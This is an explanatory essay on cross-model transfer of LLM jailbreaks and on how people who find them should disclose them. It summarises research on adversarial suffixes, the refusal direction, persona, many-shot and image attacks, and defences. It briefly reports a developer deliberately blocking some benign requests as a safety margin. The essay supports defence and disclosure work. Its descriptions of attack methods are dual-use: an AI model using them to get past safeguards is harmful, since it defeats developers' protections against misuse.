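# Cross-Model Transfer of Jailbreaks and the Decision to Disclose Them

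## Jailbreaks, transfer and the choices open to someone who finds one

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. One of the best known, "Do Anything Now", goes back to the launch of ChatGPT, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Jailbreaks often work on models other than the one they were made on, including models from other companies, which researchers call transfer. Transfer makes it harder to decide whom to tell, because a private message to one company can leave a dozen others exposed, while a public post reaches all of them at the same time as attackers.

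### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build refusal in layers, so a harmful request has to get past several systems. They train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, then add safeguard classifiers, separate systems that screen its inputs or outputs and block some of them. Some classifiers, according to CNAS, work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also lists monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers.

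In an invented example, a publisher trains the reading assistant on its website never to reveal the murderer in any of the firm's detective novels. The assistant declines when asked outright, but when a reader asks for a book-club quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key, the key names the murderer. The quiz request is a jailbreak because it obtains the help the publisher ruled out, in a form the training did not cover. The publisher then adds a second layer, a classifier that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name. This stops the quiz, but it also blocks a harmless answer to a reader who has lost track of the characters.

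Real developers face the same trade-off. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, a slightly disguised harmful request is more likely to be blocked. The drawback is that users are also refused help with some ordinary work.

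CNAS gives the standard explanation for why gaps remain. Machine learning approximates the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer from a finite set of examples. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, and an attacker needs only one point where the approximation is wrong.

### Universality, transfer and reliability

A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests on the same model. Researchers apply different standards. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, argues in *State of Jailbreaks* that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. An attacker therefore needs a jailbreak that keeps working, not just one harmful answer.

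Transfer is whether a jailbreak works across models rather than across requests, for example whether the quiz wording also works on a rival publisher's assistant. Neither property implies the other, since a jailbreak can get one model to answer almost any request but fail on all others, or get one narrow kind of answer from ten models. Even professional writers confuse the two. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, concluded from a universal jailbreak reported by AISI that such findings are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". That follows only if the jailbreak also transfers, and its universality is not evidence that it does.

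A jailbreak's reliability is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the refused help, as scored by a stated judge (a person or, more often, another model). Most attacks on language models score above 0% but below 100%, according to the tutorial *LLM Security*, and the result depends on what the attacker asks for. The same wording may fail on a request for hate speech and succeed on a different request.

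A single percentage can therefore describe very different situations. A rate of 10% might mean that every request succeeds on one try in ten. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 88% for p = 0.1 and n = 20. Or it might mean that one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, in which case repetition doesn't help the attacker. Repetition also risks detection, since a developer can notice a run of refused requests from one account.

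Transfer comes in degrees, depending on what carries over. In the strictest case, the same text works unchanged on a second model. The clearest examples are adversarial suffixes, strings that attackers find by automated search and add to a request to prevent refusal. The classic search method needs the model's parameters, so attackers run it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and the developer can't recall afterward. They then try the suffixes on closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service and which the developer can change at any time. Researchers have measured how often this succeeds in laboratory tests.

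A looser case is a lightly adapted template, which keeps the framing but changes a few details to suit the new model. The loosest case is the general idea. "Ask for the secret inside a teaching exercise" gives an attacker nothing to paste, but a patient person could use it to rebuild the quiz trick for any reading assistant. A test that only pastes exact text will therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the idea may still work when the exact text fails. For example, FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks and recombined them automatically, which produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of the four models. Some of the blocks came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

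### What the finder can do

The standard reference on this decision in software security is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? A companion page, *Disclosure Choices*, lists the options as no, private, limited or full disclosure. For a jailbreak that transfers, private disclosure can be divided further by how many companies are told, which gives the finder about six options.

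Someone who finds a jailbreak can withhold it and hope that nobody malicious finds the same one. CERT/CC concedes that there is little evidence on how this turns out, since withheld flaws stay hidden. People do independently rediscover software flaws, though CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls documented cases relatively rare. There is reason to expect more rediscovery with jailbreaks, because they are written in ordinary language and much of the material for them is already public.

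The finder can tell one vendor, usually the company on whose model the jailbreak first worked, and this appears to be common. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers either report nothing or tell a single developer and miss the other affected firms. Reward programs for jailbreak reports can also discourage wider disclosure, because they often come with confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, find it legally unclear whether someone who signs one may report the same jailbreak to a second company.

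Reporting a jailbreak to several vendors takes work that a software researcher would often not have to do. The finder first has to learn which models are affected by trying the jailbreak on them, which can breach the companies' usage policies. The finder then needs a way to contact each vendor. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors they studied offered no disclosure channel.

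A coordinator passes a finder's report to every affected vendor and manages the embargo, the agreed period in which those told of a flaw keep it private. One advantage is that the participants need fewer lines of communication. CERT/CC points out that N participants form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a finder and ten vendors who all talk to each other need 55 lines. With a coordinator in the middle, they need 11. The drawback is the risk of leaks, which CERT/CC warns grows as an embargo includes more parties and runs longer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a reporting system built for AI flaws that affect several models or providers.

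The finder's two remaining options are to publish the idea but hold back anything that works as written, or to publish working text or code. CERT/CC describes limited disclosure in software as a way to slow attackers while giving users enough information to protect themselves. Supporters of full disclosure believe it lets customers demand action and lets other researchers reproduce and confirm the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard open publication of a powerful jailbreak as unsafe, because attackers could extract dangerous information before the developers respond.

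These options can also follow one another. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed time. In software, the vendor or coordinator generally checks the report and ranks it against others, the vendor writes and tests a fix, the parties publish the flaw with its remedy, and the people who run the software install the update. The guide describes the aim as a balance between giving defenders the means to act and not adding to attackers' advantage. Language-model research has adopted the outline of this process. The *LLM Security* tutorial recommends notifying the developer, allowing a fixed period, commonly 30 to 90 days, and then releasing the details. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics have required disclosure since April 2025. The tutorial also notes that new attacks tend to start in small chat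 groups and reach social media within a week, so a paper embargoed for 90 days may describe an attack that is already public.

### Where the comparison with software bugs breaks down

A software exploit tends to work every time, and an attacker who can run code on a machine can run any code. A jailbreak's success rate varies with the request, so a vendor cannot confirm a report or a fix with a single trial. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about model outputs to include statistics on how often the bad behaviour appears.

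Fixes are also partial. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, the company acknowledged, flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre draws a similar contrast for prompt injection, a related weakness in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. The Record reported that SQL injection, an older flaw that lets attackers slip commands into a database query, has a known and complete remedy.

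There is disagreement over how quickly and effectively jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term, cross-disciplinary work and do not suit disclosure programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Developers of closed models can also deploy fixes faster than most software companies, because they change the service once and every user gets the new version without installing anything. Developers of open-weight models cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and Davies points out that anyone who can alter the weights can remove the guardrails altogether.

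For disclosure, the most important difference between jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws is that the same jailbreak weakness appears in products that share no code. When a software flaw affects many vendors, the cause is usually a common component, and in principle someone can trace who ships it. Two language models from rival companies have no such component to trace. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They could increase transfer by training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless prompts. The relevant similarity is therefore in what the models have learned, which a list of suppliers would not show.

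CERT/CC faced this problem before chatbots, when it published a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning, is vulnerable to inputs crafted to make it err. It then asked whom to contact. The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional approach, in which one vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws.

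Users can respond to a software advisory by updating or switching products, but with a jailbreak the user may be the attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the model. Even so, NCSC and AISI think programs that reward reports of safeguard bypasses could help in much the same way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

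### The question in two halves

Publishing a jailbreak gives attackers a method that may work against many models, but it also lets developers test their own models, including small companies that the finder would not have thought to contact. According to Anthropic's summary, the security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers from responsibly published reports about software. That view is harder to apply to jailbreaks that transfer, because each developer has to make its own fix, while an attacker refused by one model can try the next. The danger therefore lasts until the slowest developer has acted. How much an attacker benefits also depends on the jailbreak's capability gain, meaning what it lets them do beyond what other available tools already allow. For example, the quiz trick has no capability gain if the murderer's name is already in an online encyclopedia,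 even if it works on many assistants.

Reporting a jailbreak privately to one vendor lets that vendor fix it without making the method public. Other vendors with vulnerable models do not know to look for it, and their models stay exposed to anyone who already has the jailbreak or finds it independently. How many vendors this affects depends on how widely jailbreaks transfer between models, which researchers first measured systematically with adversarial suffixes.

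## Optimized suffixes in laboratory tests from open models to closed ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used small open-weight models to generate adversarial suffixes and tried them on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their program alters a suffix piece by piece and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. As far as they knew, nobody had previously shown that automatically generated jailbreaks could transfer reliably to a wide range of models.

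To find suffixes that would transfer, the researchers scored each candidate on 25 harmful requests and several models at once. They used two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and in one run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then attached the finished suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to five closed models. The table shows the attack success rates.

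| Requests sent with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it, since a patient attacker would try them all. It overstates the attack's success on Google's PaLM-2 relative to the other models. PaLM-2's answers varied between runs, so the researchers collected eight answers and counted a success if any was harmful. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran on settings meant to give the same answer every time.

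The same four suffixes succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Results also varied between models from the same vendor, as Claude 1, also from Anthropic, complied with 47.9%. The choice of source models mattered too. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, so a researcher who had tried only the Vicuna suffixes would have thought Claude 1 nearly immune. For someone deciding whom to tell, a failed test on a vendor's model is therefore weak evidence that the vendor has nothing to fix. Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with Meta as well as the three companies in the table.

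Two of their smaller findings also affect how to read transfer rates. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, which they took as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to quirks of the source models. An attacker who searches for longer may therefore end up with a suffix that transfers worse. One of the researchers also spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them through, so the automated rates are a low estimate.

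### The distillation hypothesis

Zou and colleagues thought the table's apparent trend, that newer models are harder to jailbreak, might be misleading because Vicuna had been trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. On this account, a suffix made on Vicuna was made on a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 might have looked safe partly because the researchers had no copy of it to attack.

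The researchers proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and seeing whether attacks on them improved. They also ran an early version of the test, making suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Those suffixes had the highest average success across a set of closed models. That is suggestive, but the hypothesis predicts a gain on Claude in particular, and an average over several vendors' models cannot show one. Some of their other results fit the hypothesis poorly, since suffixes made only on Vicuna did as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM-2. The researchers suggested that some transfer may occur between any language models trained on similar sources.

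In a fuller test in 2025, Angell and colleagues linked transfer to jailbreak strength and model similarity. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 inputs. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers defined an input's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and its success as the highest of the ten scores.

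The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent text. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others whose internal representations were closest to it. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links the two models share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. A score of 0.28, for example, means that the models share about 44 of every 100 neighbours. Among the most similar pairs of models, an input's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would succeed on the other. Among less similar pairs, it was only sometimes a good predictor. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

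Because this correlation could have many causes, Angell and colleagues also trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions. They used 52,000 instructions and three pairs of models from different families. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on Gemma 2 27B's answers raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the imitated one. This held for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for new suffixes that the researchers made on the imitating model. The same training within a family hardly changed similarity, probably because those models already share much of their training.

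This is good evidence that imitation can spread weaknesses, even when the imitated answers are harmless. The experiment used only open-weight models, so it does not show how much of the GPT-3.5 result came from imitation. If the mechanism also works for closed models, vendors whose models learned from the affected model's outputs need warning about a new jailbreak more than others do, but an outsider may have no way of knowing who they are.

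### The refusal direction

Similarity between models helps predict where a jailbreak will work, but it does not explain what a successful suffix does. To find out, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues examined the activations of four small open-weight models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised): Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 100 suffixes with the 2023 method, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model.

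Their analysis is based on the refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracting the average over a set of harmless ones. The result, v, is a list of numbers that points from "harmless" toward "harmful" in the model's internal space. Earlier work had found that a model refuses less when researchers subtract this direction from its activations, and refuses even harmless requests when they add it.

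If a is the model's activations on a request and a′ its activations on the same request with a suffix attached, three measures follow:

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, how far the bare request already points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, how far the suffix moves the request back along that direction, away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever change remains once the movement along v has been removed, so it captures movement at right angles to refusal.

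Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (1, 0). A request with activation (5, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 5. If a suffix changes the activation to (2, 5), the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

Suffix push predicted success on all four models. In a regression with all three measures, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2, 31 on Vicuna, 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama 3.2. It was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was stronger. Requests that already pointed strongly toward refusal were harder to jailbreak, though this effect was not statistically significant on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift slightly raised the odds on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and slightly lowered them on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the request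 it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

Ball and colleagues also changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push, and success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a much smaller sample. These gains, though small in absolute terms, suggest that the measures are more than a by-product of success.

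Nearly all of this evidence concerns suffixes that work on other requests to the same model, which is closer to universality than to transfer. The main results between models cover only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the better aligned of the two, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, suffix push and refusal connectivity predicted success much as they had within Qwen. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no effects in the regression were significant.

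The asymmetry may only show that Qwen is an easy target, since Qwen was also most vulnerable to suffixes made on Qwen itself. It may instead mean that a jailbreak strong enough to beat a well-defended model will easily beat weaker ones. If that held generally, telling only the best-defended vendor would leave the most exposed vendors uninformed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test suffixes from several strong and several weak models on the same targets.

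### Failures to transfer

Other researchers often could not reproduce transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested suffixes across 13 open models and found poor and inconsistent transfer. In the 2024 version of the paper, they rebuilt the 2023 sets of source models. Suffixes from two of the three sets transferred to some extent to one other open model, MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from the sets containing only Vicuna transferred to Guanaco. Transfer was worst to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling.

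The developers of all three families had trained them by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues found models of this type extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes made directly on them. Models that had only learned to copy example answers refused many harmful requests when asked plainly but were highly susceptible to suffixes. So a vendor's training method may matter as much to transfer as its model's resemblance to the source model.

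Later work weakens the first of these findings. Zou and colleagues had already reported 84% success on new requests with a single suffix made on Llama 2. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 100% on the same model with an improved search that makes a suffix for each request, compared with 54% for the 2023 method. Such models' resistance to direct attack seems to have depended partly on how good the search was. The resistance to transfer has lasted longer, as the newer tests on closed models show.

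Images gave the clearest negative result. Many models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can adjust a picture's pixels with the same kind of search. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Every picture jailbroke the model it was made on, for many different requests, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same language model or image-processing component. Attacking several models at once had helped with text, but a picture made against eight models worked only on those eight.

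The researchers then looked for conditions under which transfer would appear. They took models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, and made a picture to attack one of them. On the others, the picture raised a judge model's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. A picture made after one pass through the training data lost almost all its effect on the same model after three passes. The researchers got scores near the maximum on a target model only when they attacked eight of its very close relatives together.

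Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, though they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their results fit the idea that transfer depends on similarity between models, but image jailbreaks needed far greater similarity than text suffixes did. Someone who finds an image jailbreak of this kind therefore has less reason to alert a dozen vendors than someone who finds a text suffix, unless some of those vendors built on the same model.

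### Newer closed targets

Two papers from 2026 tested suffixes on closed models released after GPT-4. Xu and colleagues used 25 requests to make a single suffix on Vicuna 7B, then tested it on a set that included those 25, which slightly favours the attack. They compared their own search with the 2023 method. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is about a defence, but in a side experiment it made suffixes on three open models, using a search designed to improve transfer, and tested them on closed models.

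| Study | Source of the suffix | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Newer closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, 2023 method | 30% | 0–4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, improved method | 82% | 4–8% |
| Du and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 2% | 1–3% |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 14% | 11–20% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 4–22% |

Among newer models, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, and Du and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

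The 2023 method still had a 30% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 34.3% that Zou and colleagues had measured with suffixes from Vicuna alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges, but it suggests that the early warning to OpenAI had not removed the weakness from GPT-3.5, even if the original strings had stopped working. The same method never succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo. The improved search, one of several that build on the 2023 work, nearly tripled the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but reached only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo. So far, better attacks on open models have transferred mainly to an old closed model.

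The distillation hypothesis would explain why Xu and colleagues found that Vicuna's suffixes worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on anything else they tested. The results of Du and colleagues count against it, because Vicuna was their worst source even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 2% compared with 14% for Llama 3. The groups used different searches and different sizes of Vicuna, and neither paper isolates the cause. Ancestry seems to help under some conditions but to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

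Transfer rates of 10% or 20% can still matter, because an attacker who needs one particular answer can try several suffixes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave harmful answers to about a fifth of requests with suffixes optimized on Llama 3 or Qwen. But at these rates, suffixes are unreliable for a long project.

Du and colleagues also compared each open model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Suffixes made on the original had high success rates on the original and zero on the fine-tuned version, which they present as near-zero transfer between a model and its adapted copy. Their fine-tuning was a defence built to defeat suffix searches, so the result shows that the defence works against existing suffixes. They did not test whether fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers' questions, has the same effect. Their success rate also excludes harmful answers whose suffix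 contains one of the defence's marker tokens, because the defence treats those attacks as traceable. A rate of zero therefore does not mean that the model gave no harmful answers.

More recent claims of transfer to leading models are hard to trace. The description of CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026) mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but does not name a study. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, is a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs Gray Swan AI, a company that holds contests in breaking AI systems. He co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper, and the wording matches its findings, so that is probably the study meant. If so, the frontier systems were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the remark is not evidence about the models of 2026.

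### Judges, model versions and missing classifiers

The newest closed models in these experiments, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old by late 2026, and both were the lighter, cheaper versions in their ranges. Zou and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 identified by its date, but later papers often give only the general name, and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. A success rate on a closed model therefore describes one service at one time, and other researchers may be unable to reproduce it.

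The success rates also depend on how each study judged whether an answer was harmful. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, with people settling some doubtful cases. Du and colleagues relied on a score from GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues used a text filter, then GPT-4 Turbo, then human reviewers. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges often mark an answer as a success merely because it is not a refusal, which makes transfer look more common than it is. A good judge model can agree closely with people, and Ball and colleagues measured 98.65% agreement for theirs. But agreement that an answer looks harmful does not show that it would help someone do harm, and none of these experiments measured capability gain.

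Most of the tests attack a bare model without safeguard classifiers, which is their largest difference from real services. Zou and colleagues noticed what appeared to be a filter on Claude's public chat page that blocked some requests before they reached the model, while the API had no such filter. A suffix that works through one of a company's interfaces may therefore fail through another.

Du and colleagues compared their own defence with others, including classifiers, by running five automated attacks on each of three open models. With no extra defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, cut this to about 26% when it screened inputs. Two newer classifiers, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, cut it to 1% or less, but WildGuard added about 2 seconds to each request and GuardReasoner added more than 10.

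These figures probably overstate how well the classifiers work, because the attacks were standard searches against the chat model alone. An attacker who knows about a classifier can search for a suffix that gets past both the classifier and the model. Zou and colleagues predicted this in 2023, noting that attackers had defeated every such detector in image recognition once they targeted it directly. Angell and colleagues still recommend classifiers over further training of the model. They argue that attackers can use an imitation of a model to attack any safeguard in its weights, while a company can inspect and update a separate classifier independently of the model.

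The simplest filter that Du and colleagues compared blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as the near-gibberish of most optimized suffixes. It cut the 2023 method's success rate on Vicuna from 71% to 9%. AutoDAN, an automated attack, produces readable sentences that the filter does not detect as unusual, so its success rate stayed at 49% on Vicuna and 61% on Qwen.

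## Persona, many-shot and other plain-language attacks tested across vendors

An optimized suffix is gibberish to a person, and it works on a second model only if that model processes it much as the first one did. Readable jailbreaks use abilities that developers want every capable model to have, such as playing a character, learning from examples or interpreting a poem. The quiz request that got a publisher's assistant to reveal the murderer worked because the assistant knew how to write quizzes, and a rival publisher's assistant knows how to write them too. Vendors can't remove these abilities without making their models less useful, so they have to train a model to refuse a harmful request in every form it can understand.

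*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) traces such attacks to two weaknesses that Alexander Wei and colleagues described in 2023. One is competing objectives, where the request puts a model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the request takes a form that the model can process but that its refusal training did not cover. Neither weakness requires two models to be closely similar. Similarity probably still helps transfer, since the imitation training that Angell and colleagues tried improved it for readable jailbreaks too.

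### Personas

A model that refuses a question may answer it when playing a character. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to invent characters who would willingly answer forbidden questions and to write prompts that would get a model to play them. This took less than ten minutes and cost under $3 for each kind of harm. The paper tested the same prompts on three models, collecting 45 answers from each model for each of 43 kinds of content that vendors' policies forbid, or 1,935 answers per model.

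| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.2% | 35.9% |

GPT-4 also judged the answers. In a sample of 300 that the researchers labeled themselves, 91% of the answers GPT-4 marked harmful were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the rates in the table are probably too low.

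Claude 2 almost completely resisted Zou and colleagues' suffixes, yet it was the most vulnerable of the three models to persona attacks. Shah and colleagues take this as support for the distillation hypothesis. A simpler reading is that resistance to one kind of jailbreak is weak evidence of resistance to another. Either way, someone with a plain-language jailbreak should not leave a vendor off the disclosure list because its model resisted suffixes.

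The paper's headline figure, a 185-fold increase on GPT-4, is less informative than the 42.5%, because the baseline was about two harmful answers out of 860. The average also combines different kinds of harm. Across the three models, the prompts produced xenophobic content 96% of the time, but help with malware 10% of the time and encouragement of theft 3% of the time. GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit questions, so some were mild. For the genocide-advocacy category, it asked for thoughts on population control methods. Much of what transferred was offensive opinion, which gives a user little added capability.

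### Many examples in one prompt

Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to get past models' refusals. Its prompts contain a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's own question. The attack became practical when vendors enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

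On Claude 2.0, prompts with five examples did not work at all and prompts with 256 worked consistently, for requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. Claude 2.0 was also the judge, prompted to classify answers as refusals or harmful, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of 2,000 test cases.

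The researchers found that success followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is the average over many questions. C reflects how unlikely the answer is to begin with, α is how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor that the curve approaches.

For a hypothetical model with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the right-hand side is 4 after four examples, so the probability of the harmful answer is about 2%. After 64 examples the right-hand side falls to 1 and the probability rises to about 37%. After 256 examples they are 0.5 and about 61%. If safety training doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples rather than 64 to reach 37%, which is still possible if the context window is long enough.

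In Claude models, ordinary safety training and training on many-shot prompts both raised C and left α largely unchanged. Larger models had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Performance on harmless tasks also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism that makes examples useful to ordinary users. Anil and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging the models' ability to learn from examples.

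The evidence across vendors is narrower than the evidence on Claude. The researchers gave yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. After about 128 examples, all five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. The researchers could not include Google's models because those models did not provide the probabilities needed for the measurement. The results are good evidence that models from four developers learn bad behaviour from examples in the same way, but they do not show that all five models would help with a weapon. The tests on weapons and disinformation used Claude 2.0.

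The basic attack also needs access through an API, because chat websites such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

Later work indicates that the weakness persists in models released after 2023. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Repeated examples, and even random filler text, could get past a model's safeguards. A filter that looks for harmful examples would miss such prompts.

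Defences outside the model's training have done better. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that one method of screening and altering prompts cut the attack's success from 61% to 2%. It also mentions briefing other developers in advance. According to the full paper, the method surrounds the prompt with warnings, and the result comes from requests about deception with 205 examples. Adding sample refusals to the prompt cut success only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warnings reduce a model's usefulness. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that uses fewer resources, adding one fixed safety example without retraining.

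### Poems and folktales

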